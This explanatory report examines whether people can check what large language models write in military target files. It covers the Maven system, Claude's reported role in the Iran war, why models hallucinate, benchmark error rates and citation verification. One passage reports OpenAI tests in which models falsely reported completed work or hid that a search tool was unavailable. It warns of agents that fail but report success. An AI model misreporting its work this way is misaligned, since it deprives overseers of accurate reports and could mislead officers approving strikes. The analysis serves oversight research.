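# Can humans check what large language models tell them in lethal targeting?

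## How targets are chosen and where language models come in

Targeting is the military work of deciding what to attack, with which weapon and when. Staff officers gather reports, photographs and intercepted messages, turn them into lists and summaries, and pass these up to someone with the authority to order a strike. Since 2024 the US military has used large language models in this work. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and operate other software. It can also write false statements as fluently as true ones. A person still approves the strike, and the question is whether that person can tell if what the model has written is true.

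Software of this kind is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations but uses no force itself. For example, it might find a tank in a video and alert an officer. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and strikes targets on its own, as a drone does when it searches a valley and attacks whatever matches a stored description of a tank. Palantir, which builds the main American targeting platform, describes its product as decision support. The company maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. This arrangement relies heavily on those humans to catch the system's errors.

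### From the commander's request to the strike order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* includes a six-step description of the process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. First, a commander asks for targeting options for a particular scenario. An intelligence directorate then uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. This second step also brings in no-strike lists, which name buildings, such as schools, that forces are not to attack. Next, a weapons planner, or "weaponeer", matches targets with the available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write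 air tasking orders, which give units their missions. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

This sequence is simplified, but it shows that nearly every step after the second depends on the second. The weapons planner picks a bomb for the building the intelligence analysts described. The lawyer estimates the harm to civilians from the number of people the analysts reported nearby. Unless one of them goes back to the images, several officials can review a strike while all relying on a single sentence about who lives next door. The no-strike list has the same weakness, since it protects a school only if somebody has already recorded the building as one.

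Joshi's steps fit deliberate targeting, in which staffs plan attacks in advance against known targets. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. In both cases the staff must settle what the target is, where it is, who is near it and why they are allowed to attack it, but with the launcher they must do so before it drives back in. The typical errors probably differ too. Deliberate plans rely heavily on stored records, some of which will be old, while dynamic strikes rely on what overhead sensors have just picked up, which is fresh but may be ambiguous, and there may be no stored record to compare it with.

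In either case, the person who approves the strike receives a set of claims with some evidence attached, here called the target file. Before language models, people wrote it. The platform American staffs use for this work shows how much of the file software can now write.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces, at first mainly to label objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The project produced a software platform, the Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO and Ukraine also use it, and Poland's defence ministry is buying it, according to Defence24's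 *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

The fullest public description of Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and company demonstrations, so it is a better guide to what the software is meant to do than to how well the software works.

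The data feeds are the bottom layer. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Maven puts all the feeds on one map. Analysts used to consult them on disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that 97 per cent of the time went on collecting the data and 3 per cent on analysing it.

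Next, computer vision models search satellite pictures and live drone video for possible targets and mark each one on the user's screen with a yellow box. A human analyst can confirm or correct the label. From the same screen, the user can select a marked object, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. At this stage an algorithm proposes and ranks options. In CSIS's account, these options are ways to attack a target the user has already chosen, not the targets themselves, though press reports make this easy to misunderstand.

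Language models were added to Maven last, through a layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. They do roughly four kinds of task.

Users can ask the system questions in plain language. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst types questions about battlefield conditions to an assistant. The scenario was hypothetical and showed planned features, but a Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes a similar setup, in which object detections from an outside AI system flow into Maven and users query them in ordinary English.

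The models summarise documents. One tool, Maven Threads, works on files that users upload. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built its own tools inside Maven during the Iran war. One summarises State Department cables that might affect its missions. Another gives the commander an account of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five people hours, according to an official in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. These are logistics tools, and nobody has independently verified the time saved, but an intelligence staff would want the same kind of summary of a stack of reports on a building.

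Language models also look for patterns and propose courses of action. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's mapping and imagery service), told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. He also described models helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out possible responses. The Palantir post of March 2026 describes an assistant that takes detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

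In pattern-finding, a language model works from the output of a vision model. Suppose the vision model mislabels a water tanker as a missile launcher several nights in a row. The language model counts the labels and generates a report that launcher activity has risen. An officer who reads the report is two inferences away from the images and cannot tell from it that the vehicle was a tanker. To find the mistake, the officer would have to ask which detections the claim is based on, then look at the images.

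The published figures for these functions measure speed. An anonymous official told Manson that language models bring a fivefold increase in targeting speed on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. But the smaller cell also had roughly a hundredth as many people who might notice an error in the file. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but it offers no error rates.

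### What Claude did in the Iran war

Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, supplied Maven's language functions when the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Press accounts differ on what it did there.

Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system was providing real-time targeting and "target prioritisation" for the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Claude was embedded in that system, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays the Post's report. The Post also reported, in a line quoted by Defense One, that AI tools were helping to pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage. These passages don't show that Claude itself suggested and ranked targets, because they describe Maven or "AI tools" in general, and Maven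 contains much besides Claude.

Defense One plays down Claude's role, describing it as an add-on that Maven did not strictly need and a sophisticated interface that made the operator's job simpler. It gives two reasons. First, Maven's functions for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model, and Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude arrived on classified networks. This shows that Maven could run without Claude, but it tells us little about what Claude did while it was there. Second, Joshi's understanding is that Claude made no targeting recommendations directly and helped to synchronise the other modules. This is direct evidence about Claude's role, though it rests on one well-informed journalist.

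A third account, from October, goes further than Defense One's. It appears in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republication of a BBC report. People familiar with the technology told the BBC that staff used Maven to organise satellite imagery and drone footage, which then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. A source who had seen a Palantir demonstration said officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

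How hard Claude was to remove is indirect evidence of how much it did. Two people told Reuters in March that Palantir had used Claude to build multiple prompts and workflows in Maven, and one of them said that the company would have to rebuild parts of its software, as CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, drew a similar conclusion from the months that the removal took. That sits awkwardly with the idea of a detachable add-on, though deep integration is compatible with a supporting role. (Plenty of software is painful to remove and decides nothing.)

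In June Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful", according to Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*. In October the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejected the idea that AI was picking targets and described targeting as a process. Karp was promoting the product and Sankar was answering its critics, and neither gave details that an outsider could test.

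It seems likely that Claude helped to sort and describe the material from which people chose targets, but there is little evidence that it ranked the targets itself. Even this smaller role raises the problem of checking. The word "interface" can obscure this, because an interface that answers in sentences makes factual claims. An analyst who asks what a building is for and is wrongly told that it is a weapons store may act on that answer, even though the model recommended nothing.

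On 5 October 2026 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", including Claude, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. The BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Six days later Sankar said on American television that the replacement was complete and had caused no operational disruption (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Belfiore (2026) takes Sankar to mean that Maven itself now runs without Claude, but his list of replacements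 was for the department as a whole. Most recently, on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that it was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

Sankar added that the people who build applications choose which model to use, so Maven may use more than one. An officer could receive two summaries from different models with different failings, and what the officer has learned about one model may not hold for the other.

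### Three checks and a sample target file

A statement in a target file can go wrong in different ways that call for different checks, whichever model wrote it. In an invented example, a staff is considering a strike on a building at the edge of a town, and a language model has drawn up the target file from the material in the system. The file contains five claims.

| Claim in the file | Source that the file cites | The facts |
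|---|---|---|
| 1. What it is: the building is a workshop for attack drones. | An informant's report that drone parts "may have passed through" the building. | Nobody knows what happens inside. |
| 2. Where it is: it stands at the coordinates given. | The target database, which has the same coordinates. | The coordinates are right. |
| 3. Who is there: no civilians live or work within 100 metres. | A survey from three years ago, with exactly that finding. | A clinic opened next door last year. |
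| 4. What happens there: army lorries entered the yard on three nights last week. | Drone footage that shows army lorries on three nights. | The lorries came. The same drone also filmed townspeople collecting food from the yard each morning, and the file leaves this out. |
| 5. Why it may be attacked: in an intercepted call, an officer orders the next drones for the front from this building. | An intercept, with a reference number. | No such intercept exists. |

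The check against the source tests whether a statement in the file matches the document, image or recording it came from. The reviewer compares each of the five claims with its source. Claim 5 fails because there is no source to open. Claim 1 fails if the reviewer reads carefully enough to notice that the model has turned an informant's "may have" into a fact about the building. The other three claims pass.

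Claim 3 passes although it is false, because the model accurately reproduced a survey that had gone out of date. To find the clinic, the reviewer needs the check against the world, which uses separate, current evidence to confirm that the source is right, such as a recent satellite image or a new drone flight in daylight. This takes more work than opening a file, and sometimes the evidence doesn't exist until somebody sends an aircraft to collect it. According to Defense One, an out-of-date record of this sort apparently led to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Claim 1 needs the same check even if the model is made to quote the informant correctly, because informants can be wrong.

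Claim 4 passes both of these checks, because the lorries were in the footage and they were in the yard. It misleads by leaving out the morning queue for food, which suggests that the lorries may have been carrying flour. The check for omissions is a search for relevant evidence that the output has left out. Unlike the other checks, it has no natural end. The five claims give a reviewer five sources to open, but nothing in the file points to the footage that the model left out, and nobody can look through everything from 179 or more feeds. The reviewer has to think of what else ought to exist if the file were misleading, and then look for it.

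Claims 3 and 5 are factual errors, meaning false statements in a model's output, whatever their origin. Claim 1 is a factual error only about what the informant reported. Nobody knows whether the building is a workshop, but the file attributes that claim to the informant, who reported only a possibility about drone parts. The word "hallucination" fits only claims 1 and 5, which the model misread or invented. A better language model should make fewer errors like those two, but it would still copy claim 3 from the old survey, as would a careful human clerk.

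An error in the file is material if knowing about it would change the decision to strike. If the lorries came on two nights rather than three, the error would be immaterial. The error about the clinic is very probably material. Claims 1 and 5 are harder to classify. A commander who learned only that the intercept was fictitious might go ahead because of the workshop, and one who learned only that the workshop was a guess might go ahead because of the intercept. Without either claim, all that remains is some army lorries in a yard. So a reviewer who finds one error and judges it harmless may be relying on another that nobody has found.

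A check is most useful when it is independent, meaning it does not rely on the data or reasoning that could have caused the error. A newer map does not help to check claim 3 if the mapmaker used the old survey, and a second signature does not help if the second person has seen only the file. A lawyer who reads in claim 3 that there are no civilians within 100 metres, and advises accordingly, may do every part of the job correctly even though nobody has yet looked for the clinic.

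## How language models get facts wrong, and how often

The model introduced two errors into the sample file when it invented an intercept and overstated the informant's report. Both errors read as smoothly as the correct claim about the coordinates because of how developers train these models.

### Why false statements come out fluent

In pretraining, the first of two stages of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model on a huge collection of text so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. This makes the model good at estimating which sentences are likely. It learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur on every page, but many facts follow no pattern.

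Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or career. If the training text contained Kalai's birthday once or never, the model has learned that a birthday consists of a day and a month, but not which ones are his.

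Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a well-trained model will make such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of sorting given statements into true and false. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter: take a statement, look up the probability that the model assigns to it, and label it true if the probability is above a threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly. The bound is

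err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it would mislabel in a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, so the second term is tiny when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining reduces it towards zero.

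For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text gives an approximate minimum for the model's error rate after pretraining. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that one appears so often. Most facts in a target file are more like an obscure person's birthday. The public web may mention the tenant of a workshop at the edge of a town once, or not at all.

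In the second stage, post-training, the developer makes the model more useful and tries to remove errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would average 0.6 points by guessing and get none by abstaining, so a model that always guesses gets the higher score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

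They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, and deduct nine points for a mistake. The same guess, with a 60 per cent chance of being right, would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so abstaining would be better. Commanders should set the threshold for a target file, but ordinary scoring amounts to a threshold of zero, which is less suitable for a strike than for an exam.

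Developers also often train models on the preferences of people who compare answers, and these people tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They also prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). An analyst who asks a model to confirm that a building is a drone workshop has therefore worded the question badly, because the model may simply agree. Losing the informant's "may have" is the kind of error we would expect from training that rewards confidence.

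### How a model misreads the documents it receives

Staffs don't have to rely on what a model has memorised. A system such as Maven can look up reports and place them in the model's context, the text it can take in at one time. This should remove many errors like the birthday example, because the model can read the fact instead of recalling it, but it also introduces new kinds of error.

The search may fetch the wrong passage, or cut a report short before the page where the informant retracted the claim. Long tasks can also lose information. When a session outgrows the model's context window, many systems replace the earlier part with a summary, and each summary can drop details, as OpenAI acknowledges on the launch page of its current flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search the earlier text instead, which helps only if the model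 runs the search.

A model can also misread text in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. Language models process text in fragments, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Every character also matters in grid references and vehicle registrations. Newer models probably copy these better, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model has copied a string correctly because it is short.

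Conflicting sources are harder, because there may be no correct text to copy. Suppose one report describes a warehouse as empty since May and another describes deliveries there in June. A model can report both, but if an officer has asked for a one-page brief, it may include only one, or write that activity "resumed" in June, which is in neither report. If a source is wrong, a model that summarizes it accurately will repeat the error.

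### Error rates for recall

How often a language model makes mistakes depends so much on the task that no single error rate describes a model. Anthropic, for example, publishes no single hallucination rate. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the company distinguishes three kinds of error: wrong answers given from memory, invented inputs (such as the contents of a file the model never opened), and failures to correct a user's false premise.

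The best current figures are for recall and come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models may decline to answer without penalty. The net score ranges from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right, and is zero if right and wrong answers are equal in number. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. The table combines these published scores. Figures marked "about" are calculated from them, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

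| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | about 66% or less | about 18% or less | about 16% or more | about 53% or less |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | about 48% or less | about 2–4% | about half or more | 4% |

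Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. It is the better model when wrong answers do no harm. A targeting staff might well prefer Argon, which leaves half the questions unanswered, because staff can see which answers are missing and look for them.

The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. Fable answered about 90 questions in every hundred and got 22 wrong. Those 22 are about 70 per cent of the roughly 32 questions it did not answer correctly, not 70 per cent of all its answers. The rates that karozieminski reports in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* should be read the same way. They are 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of April 2026, and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

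Models have improved quickly on this test. In the original version, with 6,000 questions, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and Carbon now scores 54 on the revised set.

A new version of a model may abstain more or less often than the one before it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a quarter as many wrong answers as its predecessor by abstaining when uncertain, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Shipped With Honesty Improvements and Mid-Conversation System Messages* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report Anthropic published with the release. After an update, an officer may therefore have to relearn what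 it means when the software gives no answer.

Astra is not among the leaders on this benchmark, and OpenAI tested it differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI counted the responses that contained any error and those that repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations where models had already failed.

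The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. These figures appear to come from a test of whether the model makes false claims about its own abilities and tools, so they don't measure how often it misstates facts about a building. The article also notes that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced any of the company's results at the time of release.

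### Error rates for other tasks

For the work that a targeting staff would actually give a model, the published tests mostly measure something adjacent.

To summarise supplied documents accurately, a model must find the relevant passages and report them faithfully. Models have become very good at finding passages. OpenAI tested Astra on a task that hides eight similar items in a very long text and asks for a particular one, with no credit for abstaining. Astra scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (word fragments) and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million. Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. But the task specifies which item to find, so it does not measure whether a model deciding for itself what is important would mention the morning queue for food. On faithfulness, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs.

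Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, comes closer to what a military staff would need. It compares each piece of work with its source documents and gives no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. An equivalent for intelligence summaries would be more informative than another test of general knowledge. The early military literature contains little testing of this kind. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report, and judged that it kept the essential points, but they did not count errors. When they repeated one of their conversations on another day, the answers had changed for no apparent reason, so checking one summary does not show that the next will be accurate, even if it is based on the same documents.

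Extracting names and coordinates leaves less room for error than summarising, because one wrong digit in a grid reference sends the bomb to the wrong place. The 96.3 per cent figure for very long texts is an average over passages of ordinary text, so it doesn't measure how often a model gets a whole string of digits exactly right.

Common multilingual benchmarks also don't measure what a staff would want to know about translation. Global-MMLU-Lite, for example, tests general knowledge in different languages. A model could do well on it and still mistranslate a slang word for "lorry" in a noisy phone call between two people who expect to be overheard. Anthropic cautions that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

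Astra scored 92.7 per cent at pointing to the right item in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9 per cent for Sol. Screenshots are sharp and always contain the item, whereas a launcher in a satellite picture may be hidden under a net, and what looks like a launcher may be a water tanker. Even a system's owners can misjudge its accuracy in practice. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher, told PBS that an Air Force targeting model was less accurate than the 90 per cent the service had believed.

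Agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with other software, fail most often. On AutomationBench, a test of office work across several applications, Astra scored 41.4 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4. Astra did much better at searching the web for obscure facts, scoring 91.5 per cent on BrowseComp. A low score on AutomationBench reflects unfinished work rather than false statements. The danger for a reviewer is an agent that fails but reports success.

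OpenAI gave models coding tasks likely to elicit false reports of completed work, and Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. In a second test, the models needed to search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both tests exaggerate the problem on purpose and leave out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses to prevent such behaviour. Still, the second failure could easily occur in targeting. If an agent lost its connection while checking a building against the no-strike list and reported "no entry found", the officer would see the same words as after a real search.

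No public error rate exists for the classified use of language models in targeting. Even which tasks the models perform is uncertain. In March, a month into the Iran campaign, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly how the US military was using Maven there. Scores on civilian tests could overstate or understate the models' accuracy in targeting. Maven supplies its models with documents, which should make them more accurate than a model answering from memory. But intelligence reports are fragmentary and some of the people in them are lying, and Kalai and colleagues list material unlike the training text among the known causes of error.

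### Are these models only 50 per cent accurate?

Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She argues that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting and that it makes things up, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She doesn't tie the number to a particular task or model.

A figure of fifty per cent accuracy fits some tasks. On the Artificial Analysis test, a net score of zero means that half of a model's answers are wrong, and all but three models scored zero or lower when the test appeared. Fifty per cent was, if anything, too high at the time for hard questions answered from memory. It is roughly right for agents doing office work, if accuracy means finishing the job.

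The figure is too low as a general description of models in late 2026. The best current models do better on most of the other tasks here. Fable 5.1 is right about three times in four when it answers hard questions from memory, and Carbon is right more than nine times in ten. Models are more accurate still when they retrieve information from long documents.

Khlaaf's broader argument still holds after the correction. She adds that models do badly in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war, and the scores above don't rule that out. She also compares the models' reliability with what engineers have long required of safety-critical systems. A component that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would also fail to meet that standard.

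Her claim that hallucination is an inherent property of these models is weaker. A proof by Xu and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, supports her by showing that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use to an intelligence staff. The two results are compatible, because a program that may decline does not have to be right about everything. Errors are unavoidable in a model that must always answer, and Argon's scores show how far abstaining can reduce them, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

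### Illustration 1: small error rates add up in a file

Suppose a target file contains 20 claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another. The numbers are invented. The chance that a given claim is right is 0.98, and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is 67 per cent. The rest of the files contain at least one error:

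1 − 0.98^20 = 33 per cent

So a model that is 98 per cent accurate on claims produces a faulty file one time in three. For only 2 per cent of files to be faulty, the error rate per claim would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

OpenAI's own measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the company found that 0.8 per cent of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, but 5.8 per cent of its responses had at least one major error. A supplier could quote either figure, but the share of responses with a major error is closer to what an approving officer needs, because officers approve whole files.

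The calculation's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If the model misidentifies the building in its first step, its claims about the tenants, traffic and neighbours may all concern the wrong place. Khlaaf makes this point about targeting software generally in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, where she describes a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. When errors cluster like this, fewer files contain errors, but those files contain more of them. At the extreme, 2 per cent of the files would be wrong in all 20 claims and the other 98 per cent would have no errors. The average would be 0.4 errors per file whether the errors were clustered or independent, so an audit that reported only the average would not reveal the clustering.

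### Illustration 2: when most of the alarms are false

The other calculation concerns software that sorts people, as Israel's Lavender system did in Gaza. Its numbers are also invented. In a population of one million, 3 per cent are fighters. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 97 per cent of everybody else (its specificity).

There are 30,000 fighters, and the classifier flags 27,000 of them. There are 970,000 other people, and it wrongly flags 3 per cent of them, which is 29,100. Altogether it flags 56,100 people, of whom 27,000 are fighters:

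27,000 / 56,100 = 48 per cent

More than half of the people on the list are there by mistake. Yet the classifier has sorted 967,900 of the million people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 97 per cent accurate. Khlaaf's figure of 50 per cent would also be fair, because it would describe only the people on the list, while the maker's figure covers all million.

The result depends heavily on how rare fighters are. In a group where 30 per cent are fighters, about 93 per cent of the people the same classifier flagged would be fighters. In a group where only 1 per cent are, the figure would be about 23 per cent. An army that tests its software on captured members of an armed group and then runs it on a whole city will therefore get far more false alarms than the test suggested. The same arithmetic applies if a language model sorts people by reading a file on each one.

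### Which errors matter, and which files contain them

Most factual errors do not affect the decision to strike, because a file has many details and the decision depends on only a few of them. Other errors concern a point that separate evidence also supports, so correcting them does not defeat the case for the strike.

This makes the first illustration somewhat less alarming. If one error in ten is material, each claim has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a material error, and about 4 per cent of files contain at least one. If a model with these hypothetical error rates had written files for 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in Iran, about 40 of the files would have contained an error that should have stopped or changed the strike.

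Knowing that 4 per cent of the files contain errors would not help anyone find the 40 that do, because they read like the rest. The average may also be too low for the files that most need checking. If models do worst on facts that rarely appear in writing, errors should be more common in a file on a farmhouse that one informant once mentioned than in a file on a famous air base. An audit of air base files would then underestimate the error rate in farmhouse files.

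A model could in principle flag its own doubtful claims, but only if it were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 per cent of the statements to which it gives 90 per cent confidence are true. The evidence is mixed. Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. The stage of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the second stage of training. Staffs use models that have been through both stages and ask them for free text, so the pessimistic finding is probably the better guide.

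Calibration alone would not be enough. A weather forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A model that attached "98 per cent" to all 20 claims in the first illustration would be right about its overall accuracy, but the reviewer couldn't tell which claims to check first. The reviewer needs the confidence to drop on the false claims. It might drop for a blurred digit or a garbled name, but there is no reason for it to drop for the sample file's claim about civilians nearby, which matches its source exactly.

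## What a reviewer must see to check an output

A model's confidence does not reliably drop when its claims are false, so a reviewer has to check the claims against evidence. Each claim in the sample file needs different evidence, and for each one the reviewer may be given something that only resembles that evidence.

| Claim | What the reviewer must see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drone workshop | The informant's exact words, and other evidence about the building | The other evidence comes from the same informant |
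| 2. Coordinates | A dated image that fixes the building's position without using the target database | Somebody copied the image's label from the database |
| 3. No civilians nearby | The date of the survey, and a recent image or flight | Nobody has looked since the survey |
| 4. Army lorries | The original footage, including the parts that the file leaves out | The software keeps no record of what it left out |
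| 5. Intercepted call | The recording or transcript | The reviewer lacks permission to open it |

### Links to the exact passage

Claims 1 and 5 misread or invent their sources, so a link to the exact passage would expose both errors. A link to the whole document would help less, because the reviewer may have to read forty pages to find the informant's "may have". In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers with a tool that picks out the source passages behind each answer. They judged it showed the right amount of text 82 per cent of the time. When passages were missing or inadequate, they often went back to keyword searches.

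A model can cite a relevant web page that doesn't support its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions in reports with links to web pages. Software opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model.

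The models' citations supported their claims less often as the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, 79 per cent of its citations supported their claims. This fell to 46 per cent with ten uses and 17 per cent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Throughout, more than nine links in ten still worked and led to a relevant page.

These percentages don't apply directly to target files. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, left it out or was unclear, so some of the failures may be true statements with the wrong link. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, which probably added failures. The models were older than today's and cited live web pages rather than an organisation's own files. Still, their links nearly always opened and led to a page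 on the right subject, so an officer who confirms only that a link opens and that the document is about the right building could miss an unsupported claim.

Adding more links doesn't solve the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that agents built to write long research reports had the highest rates of invented links, although they cited far more sources. Links also make every claim look equally well supported. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that they don't show which statements are likely to be wrong. A faithful citation may also lead to a poor source. For example, a model could quote the informant in claim 1 exactly, but the informant would still be weak evidence of what the building is. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which scored the citations of ten models,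 found a trade-off between reporting sources faithfully and choosing suitable ones.

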